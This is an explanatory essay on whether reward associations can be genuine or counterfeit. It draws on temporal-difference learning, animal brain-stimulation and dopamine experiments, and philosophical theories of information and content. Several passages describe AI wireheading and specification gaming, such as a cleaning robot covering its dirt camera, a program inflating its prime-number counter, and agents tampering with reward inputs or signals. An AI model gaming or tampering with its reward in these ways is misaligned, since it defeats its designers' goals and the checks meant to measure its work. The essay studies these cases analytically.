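# What Makes a Reward Association Genuine Rather Than Counterfeit

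## What a reward association is, and what could be fake about it

A reward association is a learned link between a reward and a cue or action. An animal, person or computer program that gets a reward in the presence of the cue, or after the action, comes to value that cue or action more. Psychologists study such links as conditioning. Engineers build them into machines through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, receives a number after each attempt, and shifts towards whatever brings high numbers.

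Most reward associations look genuine. A dog that runs to the kitchen at the sound of a tin opener has learned a connection between tin openers and food. Others look counterfeit. An animal can learn to press a lever because an experimenter passes current through an electrode in its brain after each press, and a cleaning robot can learn to cover the camera it uses to detect dirt. In both cases, reward arrives without any of the events that normally accompany it. Calling these associations fake implies a standard that genuine ones meet, but it is not obvious what that standard is, or whether one exists for a creature that nobody designed.

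### How a bird comes to value red

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system already enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at a pellet and eats it, which brings reward. The visual state becomes connected to pecking, and the bird starts to pick out red pellets from everything else on the ground. Butlin suggests that the pellets might bring reward because they taste good. We can add that they also nourish the bird, and that birds of this kind evolved to like the taste because food that tasted that way usually kept them alive. The colour is then the cue, the taste triggers the reward, and nourishment seems to be the purpose.

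Reward and value are different here. Haas's guide for philosophers, *Reinforcement learning*, illustrates the difference with coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has a high expected value because it is a step toward drinking the coffee. Similarly, the sight of a red pellet doesn't feed the bird, but the bird values it for what tends to come next.

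How does the value get there? One widely used method is temporal-difference learning, which Haas explains with weather forecasts. Suppose Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and Tuesday's forecast gives 60%. A forecaster could wait until Saturday to find out how good Monday's guess was. But Tuesday's guess rests on newer information, so the forecaster can correct Monday's at once, by moving it down. Temporal-difference learning treats value the same way. It corrects each estimate by the next estimate, plus whatever reward turned up in between:

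error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the value that the bird currently gives to its situation, V(next) is the value of the situation that follows, and r is the reward. The factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each trial the estimate moves by a fraction of the error, and that fraction is the learning rate. (Butlin gives the formula for pairs of a situation and an action, but the idea is the same.)

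A bird receives a reward of r = 1 from eating a red pellet, and its learning rate is 0.1. No further reward follows the meal, so V(next) = 0. The bird has not yet learned anything about red, so V(red) starts at 0.

| Trial | Value of red before | Error | Value of red after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

After n trials the value is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.65 after ten trials and 0.88 after twenty. The error shrinks as the bird comes to expect the reward.

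Value also spreads backwards. Suppose that, from the eleventh trial on, the feeder clicks just before each red pellet drops. The click itself brings no reward, so r = 0 at that moment, but a situation worth 0.65 follows it. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.59, and the value of the click rises from 0 to about 0.06. The bird has begun to value the click because it comes before the red colour, which the bird already valued because of the taste that followed. Butlin describes this as credit passing back through the sequence that led to the reward.

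The equation includes r but not where r came from. If an experimenter replaced the pellet with a red glass bead and triggered the same reward signal by some other means, at the same strength and moment, r would still be 1. The value of red would still reach 0.65 after ten trials, and the click would still gain 0.06. (The results might be messier in a live bird, since an artificial signal need not match a natural one in timing or strength.) The bird's learning is as real with the bead as with the food, and it will peck just as eagerly afterwards.

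Haas notes that a researcher designs a machine's reward, r, to tell the program what to achieve. An animal's reward has no such designer. The taste of a pellet reaches a bird through its senses, like everything else, and something inside the bird has to turn that taste into reward. Haas leaves open how this happens, but mentions as one possibility that evolution built mechanisms for the conversion. So when someone says that a bird's reward "stands for" nourishment, no designer can confirm it.

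Haas reports that the firing of dopamine neurons closely fits the temporal-difference rule, changing when things turn out better or worse than the animal expected. So dopamine looks more like the error than like r. The difference matters little here, because a false r produces a false error. "Reward signal" can cover both, meaning the quantity inside the learner that drives its learning.

### Gravel, beads and bottle caps

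"Counterfeit" could mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

The cue might not predict reward. Suppose the bird happens to find three good red pellets in a row, but every other red thing in the yard is gravel. The three trials have brought the value of red to 0.27. Each piece of gravel then gives r = 0, so the error is negative and red loses a tenth of its remaining value. After ten pieces of gravel, it is down to about 0.09. This is an ordinary mistake about which cues predict reward, and the learning rule corrects it by itself as long as the bird keeps trying red things.

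The reward might also arrive without the thing it normally stands for, as with the glass bead. The cue predicts reward perfectly, since every bead brings r = 1, and the error falls towards zero. The learning rule has no other measure of success, so by its standard the bird keeps improving even while it starves. More experience would have fixed the problem with the gravel, but it makes this one worse.

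The reward might also stand for the wrong thing. Say an engineer builds a mechanical bird to gather ripe berries and gives it a reward of 1 for every red object in its basket, and the bird gathers red bottle caps. The fault is in what the engineer chose to reward, because the signal works as built and nobody has interfered with it.

The puzzle about counterfeit reward concerns the bead and the bottle caps. The gravel is a problem for statistics.

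*Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short guide to AI researchers' terms, draws a similar distinction. It calls cases like the bottle caps "specification gaming", where an agent arranges the world so that its reward function gives a high value in a way the creators did not intend. It then separates three kinds of tampering: feeding the reward function false inputs, changing the reward function, and interfering with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. The guide describes all three as ways of "not caring about the real world", whereas specification gaming is "caring about the real world in the wrong way". It reserves the word "wireheading" for interference with the signal itself. Many writers use the word more widely, for any case where an agent gets reward by acting on the signal or its measuring device instead of bringing about what the signal stands for. The wider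 use is more convenient here.

The target property is whatever the signal stands for. A proxy is a feature that usually goes with the target property but can occur without it. In the bird's world, redness and sweetness are both proxies for nourishment.

The bead and the bottle caps are more alike than they look. Suppose the bird tastes a red pellet made with a calorie-free sweetener, and the reward signal fires as strongly as it would for real food. If the signal stands for nourishment, the pellet is a forgery, because it has none. If the signal stands for sweetness, the pellet is genuine, and the only possible complaint is that sweetness is a poor thing to reward. The pellet, the tongue and the number r don't determine which description is right, so we need to know the target property before we can say which kind of failure has occurred, or whether any has.

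### Counterfeit utility

Writers worried about false reward in machines a little before they began calling it counterfeit. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their "utility measurement systems from corruption". Utility here is a number for how well things are going by the agent's own goals. In 2011 Tim Tyler, who writes on machine intelligence, published an essay called "Utility counterfeiting". He used the phrase for an agent that raises its own utility directly or feeds itself false sensory input. A 2014 survey of the problem by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy lists "counterfeit utility" as a keyword.

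The phrase draws on a comparison with money. Society uses money to motivate productive work, and Tyler argues in *The Wirehead Problem* that bank robbers and forgers both get the reward without doing the work. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, adds students who cheat in exams, companies that pay for favourable reviews, and people who have sex with contraception. On Yampolskiy's account, nobody in these examples does anything productive to obtain the reward.

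Getting a reward without the usual effort doesn't make the reward counterfeit. Stolen banknotes are still genuine, as are inherited ones, and a bird that finds a heap of real food has found a genuine reward. A banknote is counterfeit because of where it came from, so even a flawless copy is a forgery if a private press printed it. Judging rewards by their origin seems promising too, but a bird's reward signal has no equivalent of the issuing bank, which can settle whether a banknote is genuine.

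A more careful definition of wireheading appeared in 2012 on LessWrong, an online forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place. It counts an agent as wireheaded when the agent systematically exploits a gap between its true utility, which depends on how the world really is, and a substitute utility, which it calculates from its own model of the world. The definition's author, Anja Heinisch, was also working on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* describes an attempt to replace AIXI's reward system with a utility function.

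Utility is not reward, and Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that an agent without a reward signal cannot be in exactly the same position as a rat with an electrode. But the definition carries over fairly easily to agents that learn from reward. The reward an agent should receive in a situation can differ from the number it actually receives, and some formal models call these the true and observed reward.

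The definition works well when everyone agrees on what the agent is for. Tyler imagines a program whose task is to find prime numbers, with a counter that records how many it has found. The program discovers that it can raise the counter without testing any numbers. It has then exploited the difference between its true utility, which is the number of primes found, and its substitute utility, which is the counter.

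The bird's true utility might be nourishment, the number of its surviving offspring (in which case food matters only as a means), or the pleasure of eating sweet things. If it is pleasure, the sweetened pellet involves no gap and no wireheading. The definition gives no way to choose among these. The examples given with it also use different standards, treating stimulation of the pleasure centre as a substitute for genetic fitness and brain chemicals as a substitute for happiness. The choice of standard matters for contraception, which is on Yampolskiy's list because it is clearly fake by the standard of fitness, even though it gives a couple who want closeness and no baby exactly what they want.

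Other definitions have the same gap. AISafety.info's *what is wireheading* explains wireheading as stimulating the reward mechanism directly instead of achieving the agent's goals in the world, which is clear only to someone who knows what those goals are. Yampolskiy's discussion of sensory illusions does supply a standard, but it belongs to an external observer, who cares about the real world and whose utility the illusion doesn't raise. Humans have no explicit reward function, and Yampolskiy concludes that without a real goal, wireheading is as valid for them as any other activity. That follows only if a goal has to be explicit to be real, in which case the bird would have no real goal either.

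So the definition needs an account of "true" from somewhere else, and there are four main candidates. On a causal account, a reward is genuine when the target property caused the signal. The glass bead fails because no food helped produce r. On an intent account, the designer's purpose determines what the reward stands for. The bottle caps are counterfeit because the engineer wanted berries. On a function account, what matters is the effect that led selection to preserve the signal, so the sweetened pellet is fake if a liking for that taste spread among the bird's ancestors by getting them fed. On an evidence account, reward is information about something valuable that the agent cannot observe directly, and it is counterfeit when the way it was produced means it carries no such information. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes a similar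 idea, with agents that use the reward signal to learn a utility function.

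## Experiments that create an association without the usual reward

In an ordinary reward association, an animal does something or notices a cue, food appears, the senses register the food, and the reward signal fires. These steps nearly always occur together in the wild, so it is hard to tell what each one contributes. Since the 1940s, experimenters have found ways to remove one step and leave the others in place. Laboratory animals have learned in conditions very similar to those of the imaginary bird with the glass bead.

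### Food that comes whatever the bird does

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner describes feeding hungry pigeons on a timer, regardless of what they were doing. A clock swung a food hopper into a bird's cage every 15 seconds and held it there for five seconds. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers' counts agreed perfectly. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

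Skinner thought this happened by accident. Food arrives while the bird happens to be turning, so the bird turns more often, which makes the next food more likely to arrive during a turn too. Such habits could last a long time. One bird, fed once a minute, began hopping from its right foot to its left. After Skinner stopped the feeding, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped.

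On this account, the food is real, and the bird tastes it and lives on it. Only the link from action to food is missing. The mistake resembles the one about gravel, where a cue failed to predict reward, but it is harder to correct because the bird keeps getting fed as it turns in circles, while a bird that pecks gravel gets nothing. To discover that turning makes no difference, the bird would have to stop for a while and see the food arrive anyway.

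Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and kept more detailed records. Four of their six pigeons got food regardless of their behaviour, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. An observer logged what each bird did throughout the interval. Soon after eating, the birds circled, flapped or side-stepped, and these movements varied from bird to bird. As the next feeding approached, nearly all of them pecked at the wall around the feeder.

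The way this pecking began is a problem for Skinner's explanation that reward strengthens whatever behavior it happens to follow. During the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, so they were usually doing this when food arrived. By Skinner's explanation, the habit should have grown. Instead, pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird did not peck at all in its first seven sessions, then switched in the eighth. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment*, calls the result a direct contradiction of Skinner's account.

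Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that the birds had learned when food was due, and that pigeons peck when they anticipate food. The pecking also varied with the likelihood of food. The irregular schedule included no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird that had waited 13 seconds would get no food until the 21st. Two of the birds pecked slightly less during part of that gap. Staddon and Simmelhag also cite an earlier experiment in which pigeons kept pecking at a lit key that signalled food, even though each peck cancelled the food.

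Staddon and Simmelhag concede that this doesn't explain every case, since one of their birds kept its head in the feeder until they changed its schedule. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) later tested both explanations and favoured a third, in which the movements belong to a pigeon's normal search for food. In a later passage from *Upon Further Reflection*, reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner was still "quite sure" of his original observation and said he had often repeated it in lectures. The two sides may have been watching different movements. Staddon and Simmelhag found the movements just after feeding more eye-catching than the pecking, especially early in training, and they suspect that Skinner sometimes recorded those.

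The disagreement affects whether the birds got anything wrong. If Skinner was right, they came to value an action that did nothing. If Staddon and Simmelhag were right, the birds on the regular schedule correctly learned that food came 12 seconds after the previous delivery. Their pecking was useless, but it may not have involved any mistake about what produced the food.

### Current instead of food

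Unlike Skinner's pigeons, the rat that James Olds studied at McGill University in the early 1950s got no food. Olds, a psychologist, gave it electric shocks through an electrode in its brain while it wandered around an open enclosure. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), each shock lasted a quarter of a second, and Olds triggered it with a hand-held button. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock. Olds then gave the shocks only in that area, and later tests used a box in which a rat could trigger the current itself.

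Olds and a McGill colleague, Peter Milner, published the finding in 1954. According to NeuWrite West's summary, *Olds & Milner, 1954*, rats would press a lever continually just for a brief pulse of current to the septal area, a region deep in the brain.

Popular versions of the story often exaggerate it. A textbook caption, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, credits the most famous numbers, 5,000 presses an hour and 24 hours without rest, to an article that Olds wrote in 1956. These numbers describe only some of the rats, and 5,000 was the top rate. Pressing for a day without rest is also not the same as pressing until death, which is how the story sometimes ends. The 1956 article's title, "Pleasure centers in the brain", goes beyond the evidence too, since the behaviour shows that the current made rats press more but not that they enjoyed it.

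The rat gets no food, water or mate, the usual sources of reward. But its association is accurate in one respect, because the lever does bring current. Skinner's turning pigeon, if Skinner was right about it, got real food but had learned an action that did nothing to produce it.

An electrode stimulates whatever nerve fibres lie near its tip, so these early experiments could not show which cells mattered. Optogenetics is more selective because researchers use a virus to make chosen neurons sensitive to light, then activate them through an optical fibre. Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012) used this method in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* to imitate a natural reward more closely. A reward that is better than expected raises the firing of dopamine neurons for only about 200 milliseconds, whereas earlier work had activated dopamine receptors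 for minutes or longer. Kim and colleagues found that similarly brief bursts were enough to reinforce an action in mice. Mice will also linger in the part of a box where they receive such stimulation. The review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes an experiment in which some mice kept pressing a lever for the stimulation even when they also received a foot shock.

### A place that the mouse never visited for reward

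A rat that presses a lever is awake and at the lever when the current comes. De Lavilléon, Lacroix and colleagues (2015), in *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells in navigation*, removed both of these conditions too. They used place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The same cells fire again during sleep, when the animal is somewhere else.

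The team first let each mouse explore an arena and found a cell that fired in just one area. The mouse then went to sleep in its home cage. For an hour, a computer detected when that cell fired and, within about two milliseconds, stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that mice will work to have stimulated. Each mouse received several hundred of these stimulations, nearly all during slow-wave sleep, and they did not wake it.

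When the mice woke up and returned to the arena, they went to the cell's area sooner than before and spent four to five times as long in it, even though they had never been rewarded there. A second group of five mice received the pairing while awake and exploring, and their preference afterwards was about as strong.

The sleep result rests on five mice. The team had implanted electrodes in 40 mice, but excluded 24 for lack of a suitable place cell and another six because they would not work to receive the current. They did not assign mice to conditions at random, and they knew each mouse's condition when they analysed the data. All five mice changed in the same direction, and the paper reports a P value of 0.043. That value is an approximation, and an exact version of the same two-sided test cannot give a P value below 0.0625 with five animals. The statistical evidence is therefore weaker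 than it looks, although the change was large.

Two of the excluded mice went through the same procedure before a check showed that the current did not reward them, and neither developed a preference for the place. Across all seven mice, those that sought the stimulation most when awake also tended to show the strongest preference after sleep (r = 0.85). This is some evidence that stimulation alone was not enough and that the cell's firing had to coincide with something rewarding.

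The procedure paired a reward signal with a pattern of brain activity that normally goes with being in the place, without any rewarded thing or visit to the place. The association was also false in a way that the lever-pressing rat's was not. The mouse found nothing when it ran to its favourite spot, whereas the rat did receive current when it pressed the lever. The mouse's preference was clear in the first two test trials and had weakened by the third and fourth, much as an ordinary preference fades when the reward stops.

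### A reward that should have taught nothing

Pairing a cue with reward does not always produce learning. If a rat has already learned that a tone predicts sugar, and an experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the rat learns little about the light. Psychologists call this blocking, and the temporal-difference rule can explain it. Suppose the tone has a value of 1, the light has a value of 0, and the sugar is a reward of 1. The rat expects 1 from the two cues together and gets 1, so the prediction error is zero and neither value changes.

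Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested whether artificially producing the prediction error could restore the missing learning. They first trained rats for about two weeks to visit a port for sugar water while a sound played. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound, and the same sugar followed. One group received a one-second burst of light pulses to the dopamine neurons with each delivery of sugar. A second group received the pulses between trials instead. A third group received them with the sugar but lacked the gene that made the neurons respond to the pulses. Going by the published statistics, the three groups totaled 28 of the 115 female rats used across all the paper's experiments.

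The next day, all the rats saw the flashing light alone, with no sugar. Those that had received well-timed stimulation spent more time at the port than either other group. The difference was clear on the first trial but only borderline across all three (p = 0.055).

In the example above, stimulation might add 0.5 to the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the light would then gain 0.05 on that trial instead of nothing. But adding 0.5 to the reward would give the same result, so perhaps the stimulated rats found the sugar better. Steinberg and colleagues tested this by pairing stimulation with one of two flavours of sugar water that rats liked equally. The rats did not come to prefer the stimulated flavour, which suggests that the sugar had not become more valuable to them.

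The blocked rats had no need to learn about the light, because the tone already predicted the sugar. The stimulation supplied the missing surprise. But the light did accompany sugar, so a rat that went to the port when it saw the light had a correct expectation, even though an artificial reward signal had produced it. This association is counterfeit if tampering with the signal that produced it is enough to make it so, but it is hard to call it counterfeit if a counterfeit association has to mislead the animal.

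Steinberg and colleagues also removed the sugar. They gave rats water instead in one experiment and nothing in another, while stimulating the dopamine neurons at the moment when sugar used to arrive. Rats normally lose interest quickly in these conditions. The stimulated rats lost interest more slowly, and those given no liquid still spent more time at the port a day later, without stimulation. But stimulation did not keep visits at their original level, perhaps because it was too weak to cancel the dip in dopamine firing that disappointment causes, or because another circuit worked against it.

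### What dopamine signals

Steinberg and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that dopamine carries the prediction error. Recordings from the 1990s made this idea popular. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague found that 55% to 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in macaques followed the temporal-difference rule almost exactly, and that a fully expected reward did not change their firing.

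Experiments on choice support the same conclusion. The review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which monkeys saw two kinds of picture. Juice followed both, but after one kind the experimenters also stimulated dopamine neurons. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer the kind followed by stimulation. We would expect this if the extra dopamine increased the learned value of the picture that came before it.

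*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* argues against that interpretation. It accepts that stimulating dopamine neurons changes behaviour, but questions what the animal has learned. A rat might come to treat a light as good in itself, or it might learn that the light means sugar and go to the port because it wants sugar. Making the sugar unappealing can separate these possibilities. The rat should then lose interest in the light if it had learned that the light means sugar, but keep responding to it for a time if it values the light itself.

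In three experiments, rats received dopamine stimulation while they were learning which events went together. The cues that came before the stimulation became linked to whatever came next, including events that had no value, but did not gain value of their own. On this interpretation, a burst of dopamine makes an animal learn that one event leads to another without marking either as good.

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* proposes another rival theory, in which an animal learns by looking back after an important event, such as a reward, to work out which earlier cues probably caused it. Dopamine would then help to identify causes rather than signal the gap between an expected and an actual reward. The paper describes eight tests in which this model and the temporal-difference model make different predictions. The results favoured the causal model in every test and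 in every animal.

Some of the disagreement may come from the stimulation itself. *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation frequency* reports that rats represent the stimulation differently depending on its frequency, so a burst that teaches an association at one frequency need not act as a reward at another. The same may apply to the older electrode studies, whose currents did not copy any natural firing pattern.

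Researchers still disagree about what dopamine does, and the answer affects what an experimenter fakes by stimulating dopamine neurons. If dopamine carries a prediction error, the stimulation falsely signals that things have gone better than expected. If dopamine helps animals learn links between events, Steinberg's rats correctly learned that the light goes with sugar. If dopamine helps animals identify causes, the rats' mistake would be to credit the light with bringing sugar that would have come anyway.

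### Sugar without sweetness

The artificial signals so far all came from an experimenter's equipment, but an animal can also get the usual reward by an unusual route. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) studied mice without TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need to detect sweetness. In short tests, these mice did not prefer sugar water to plain water.

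According to Scitizen's account of the work (2008), mice given more time gradually came to prefer the side of the cage where they got sugar water. On alternate days, they had 30-minute sessions with sugar water on that side or plain water on the other. In a final session both bottles held plain water, so the mice could not have been following a taste, but they still drank almost entirely from the side where the sugar had been.

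The team repeated the experiment with sucralose, a sweetener that provides no calories. Ordinary mice drank it eagerly, while the sweet-blind mice ignored it and never developed a preference for it. The sweet-blind mice's preference for sugar therefore seems to have come from its calories, which took effect after the mice swallowed it.

Dopamine followed the same pattern, rising after both sugar and sucralose in ordinary mice but only after sugar in sweet-blind mice. So there appear to be at least two routes to the reward signal, one through the tongue and another through the food's effects inside the body. The sweet-blind mice couldn't taste the sweetness but still got the sugar, so if reward stands for nourishment, their preference was genuine.

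### Different gaps, similar behaviour

| Experiment | Food or sugar present? | How the reward signal arose | What the cue or action led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skinner's pigeons | Yes | Normally | Nothing, if Skinner was right |
| Olds and Milner's rats | No | Electrode | Current |
| Steinberg and colleagues' blocked rats | Yes | Normally, with added stimulation | Sugar that the tone already predicted |
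| De Lavilléon and colleagues' sleeping mice | No | Electrode | Nothing |
| De Araujo and colleagues' sweet-blind mice | Yes | Without sweet taste | Sugar |

In each of these experiments, the animals went back to a place, repeated a movement or responded to a cue, so associations formed without the usual reward can guide behaviour much as ordinary ones do. Some of these associations faded, but ordinary ones also fade when reward stops. Someone who saw only the trained animals would have trouble telling which had learned from food and which from an electrode.

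The experiments cannot show which of these associations are counterfeit, a problem the sweetened pellet also raised. Dopamine rises both in an ordinary mouse drinking sucralose and in a sweet-blind mouse drinking sugar. Which mouse has the counterfeit reward depends on whether the dopamine signal represents calories or sweetness, and measuring dopamine more precisely would not settle that.

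## The causal account: the signal must track the rewarded property

Sugar, sucralose and an electrode can all raise dopamine, so perhaps we should consider what raised it. On the causal account, whether a reward association is genuine depends on whether the target property caused the signal.

This section assumes for now that the target property is nourishment. Even then, explaining how food and the signal must be connected takes some work.

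### Four versions, each stricter than the last

The weakest version requires only correlation, so the signal must come on when there is food and stay off when there isn't. A sweet but empty pellet fails this test. Imagine a bird with a numb tongue and a faulty nerve that sets off its reward signal at random. By luck, the nerve fires just as the bird swallows real food at ten meals in a row. The correlation is perfect, yet the food did not cause the signal. The philosopher Fred Dretske (1983) makes a similar point about telephones in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. If two phones always ring together by coincidence, one phone's ringing carries no information about calls to the other.

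A stricter version requires that food actually caused the signal on that occasion. That rules out the lucky nerve, but the signals of a bird to which everything tastes delicious could still meet the requirement. Grain, glass and gravel would all set off this bird's reward signal at full strength, but it lives in a yard where grain is the only thing to peck. Grain therefore causes every reward it gets, even though the signal isn't a response to anything about grain in particular.

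We can also require dependence, meaning that the signal would not have come on without food. Dretske's example is a thermometer that reads 72°F in a room at that temperature. Another room may also be at 72°F, but the thermometer carries information only about its own room, because it would have given the same reading if the other room had been freezing. The undiscriminating bird fails this test because gravel would have triggered the same reward signal.

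Now suppose a bird's tongue is numb, and an experimenter watches it and sends current into its brain whenever, and only when, it swallows real food. The signal then depends on food about as closely as it could. Anyone who still thinks the reward is fake must object to the signal's route, through the experimenter's eyes and finger instead of the bird's tongue. The strictest version of the causal account therefore requires the signal to depend on the rewarded property by the normal route.

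In this table, each requirement includes the ones above it.

| Requirement | Sweet but empty pellet | Lucky nerve, real food | Undiscriminating bird, real food | Experimenter's current, real food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Counterfeit | Genuine | Genuine | Genuine |
| Causation on the occasion | Counterfeit | Counterfeit | Genuine | Genuine |
| Dependence | Counterfeit | Counterfeit | Counterfeit | Genuine |
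| Dependence by the normal route | Counterfeit | Counterfeit | Counterfeit | Counterfeit |

Strictness alone is not a good reason to adopt the bottom row. Suppose a bird eats a real pellet in a yard where someone has scattered a few empty ones that taste the same. The signal might well have come on without food, because the bird might have picked an empty pellet. So the real meal fails the dependence test because of pellets the bird never touched. Dretske accepts a parallel result for knowledge. On his view, you can't know that Jimmy has come home by seeing him at the door if it could have been his twin, Johnny. That seems reasonable for knowledge, but the bird has still eaten real food. Dependence is a better test of the general link between taste and food, which is unreliable in that yard, than of any single reward.

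The normal route is hard to define. The sweet-blind mice got their reward by an unusual route, but that hardly makes the reward counterfeit. A wire that did the job of a damaged taste nerve wouldn't seem to make it counterfeit either. If "normal" means "usual", then an electrode is the normal route for a rat that gets all its rewards from one. "Normal" might instead mean "the way the system ought to work", but then we need to know what the system is for.

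### What information the signal carries

Dretske's theory makes the idea of tracking more exact. A signal carries the information that food is present if

P(food | signal, k) = 1, while P(food | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. In words, the signal has to make food certain, and the receiver must not have been certain already. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if, given its reading, there must be some.

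Dretske requires certainty partly because information should survive copying. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A. With a threshold of 0.9, two links of 0.91 would each pass, but the probability across the chain could fall to about 0.83. Any threshold below 1 also looks arbitrary. If 94 of the 100 balls in a bag are red, you still don't know that a ball someone has just drawn is red.

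Suppose a captive bird's reward signal comes on 100 times. Real food sets it off 80 times, sweetened pellets 15 times and an electrode 5 times. The probability of food given the signal is 0.8, so by Dretske's definition none of the 100 signals carries the information that food is present, not even the 80 that food caused.

Dretske replies to this kind of worry that we always hold some conditions fixed when we work out such probabilities. A voltmeter carries information about voltage even though its spring could weaken or break. Wild birds don't have electrodes in their brains, so we can leave electrodes out of the calculation. But Dretske admits that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding what to hold fixed. That is awkward here, because whether the electrode belongs in the calculation is close to the question we wanted the theory to answer.

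Others have dropped the demand for certainty. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, calls that demand a mistake. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, proposes that a signal carries information about food if it changes the probability of food, given some background data. Suppose a bird finds food on 40% of its pecks, and on 80% of the pecks when the signal comes on. The signal then carries quite a lot of information about food. This account suits real animals better, since few natural signals are perfect. But the 80% figure applies equally to a signal from an empty pellet and one from real food, so it doesn't separate genuine rewards from counterfeit ones.

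On Dretske's theory, a signal can carry information about one property without carrying information about another that happens to accompany it. If all the spheres in some place happen to be plastic, a brain state could carry the information that something is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic, because the connection between the two is an accident. Sweetness and nourishment might be like this. A bird's tongue responds to sweetness, and no law of nature makes sweet things nourishing. But Scarantino notes that Dretske later relaxed the requirement of a lawful connection, so that any condition that explains why a correlation persists would be enough. The sugar that plants put in their fruit might be such a condition. The signal could then carry information about nourishment, even though what happens at the bird's tongue is the same under both versions of the theory.

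### If every cause counts, nothing is counterfeit

Information, as Dretske defines it, is never false. He compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. So when an empty pellet sets off the signal, the signal carries no information that food is present. But a counterfeit has to pass for something it isn't, so we can call this reward counterfeit only if the signal in some sense stands for food even when there is none.

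Causal theories of mental content try to explain how that is possible. They start from the idea that a thought is about dogs because dogs cause thoughts of that kind. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, other things cause them too, including foxes in poor light, LSD and microelectrodes. A causal theory must therefore explain why the thought means "dog", so that someone who has it on seeing a fox is mistaken, rather than "dog or fox", which would make them right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the logical term for an "or" statement. It is best known from the work of Jerry Fodor.

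The captive bird has the same problem. Food accounts for 80% of its reward signals, "food or sweetener" for 95%, and "food, sweetener or current" for all of them. The last description fits best, and only it meets Dretske's requirement of certainty. If the signal stands for that, the electrode is one of the things it properly detects, and none of the bird's rewards is counterfeit.

A related problem arises along the chain of causes. Food makes a taste nerve fire, and the nerve sets off the signal, so the signal might track either of them. Suppose food makes the nerve fire 90% of the time. The signal follows 95% of the time when the nerve fires, and comes on 5% of the time when it doesn't. The probability of the signal given food is then

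0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

while its probability given a firing nerve is 0.95. By this measure, the signal tracks the nerve better than it tracks the food. The nearer cause will always come out ahead if food affects the signal only through the nerve and sometimes fails to make the nerve fire.

The same reasoning would excuse the cleaning robot that covers its camera. If the robot's reward tracks the state of the camera, then the reward stands for a camera that shows no dirt, and it doesn't matter why the camera shows none.

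Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, tested whether probabilities alone could solve both problems. They examined eight rules for working out from probabilities what a mental state represents, and 240 combinations of those rules. Some could choose "dog" over "dog or fox", and others could choose the dog over the state of the eye, but none could do both. For example, the rule that selects whatever is most probable given the state can favour food over the nerve, but it always favours "food or sweetener" over food. They did find one strange formula, which squares the probabilities, that passed both tests, but it failed once they added the natural assumption that each rival cause makes the state more likely.

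### Fodor's one-way dependence

Fodor proposed a different way to pick out the cause that matters. Foxes make people think of dogs only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing these thoughts, foxes would stop too. But if people got better at recognising foxes, dogs would go on causing them. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. On the theory, a state means X if three conditions hold:

- It is a law that Xs cause the state.
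- Anything else that causes the state does so only because Xs do, and Xs do not depend on those other causes in the same way.
- The dependence holds now, and is not just a fact about how the causes came to work.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell made them salivate only because food already did, but salivating doesn't mean "food" in the way a thought can.

Historically, the empty pellet may set off the bird's signal only because real food does, since birds might never have come to like sweet things if sweet things hadn't fed them. But Fodor's last condition excludes history, and a bird that can't taste the difference between the pellets can't now lose its response to one and keep its response to the other. The dependence runs both ways, so the theory gives no reason to treat the real pellet as the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the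 same difficulty with jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once thought were a single stone, jade, because they couldn't tell them apart.

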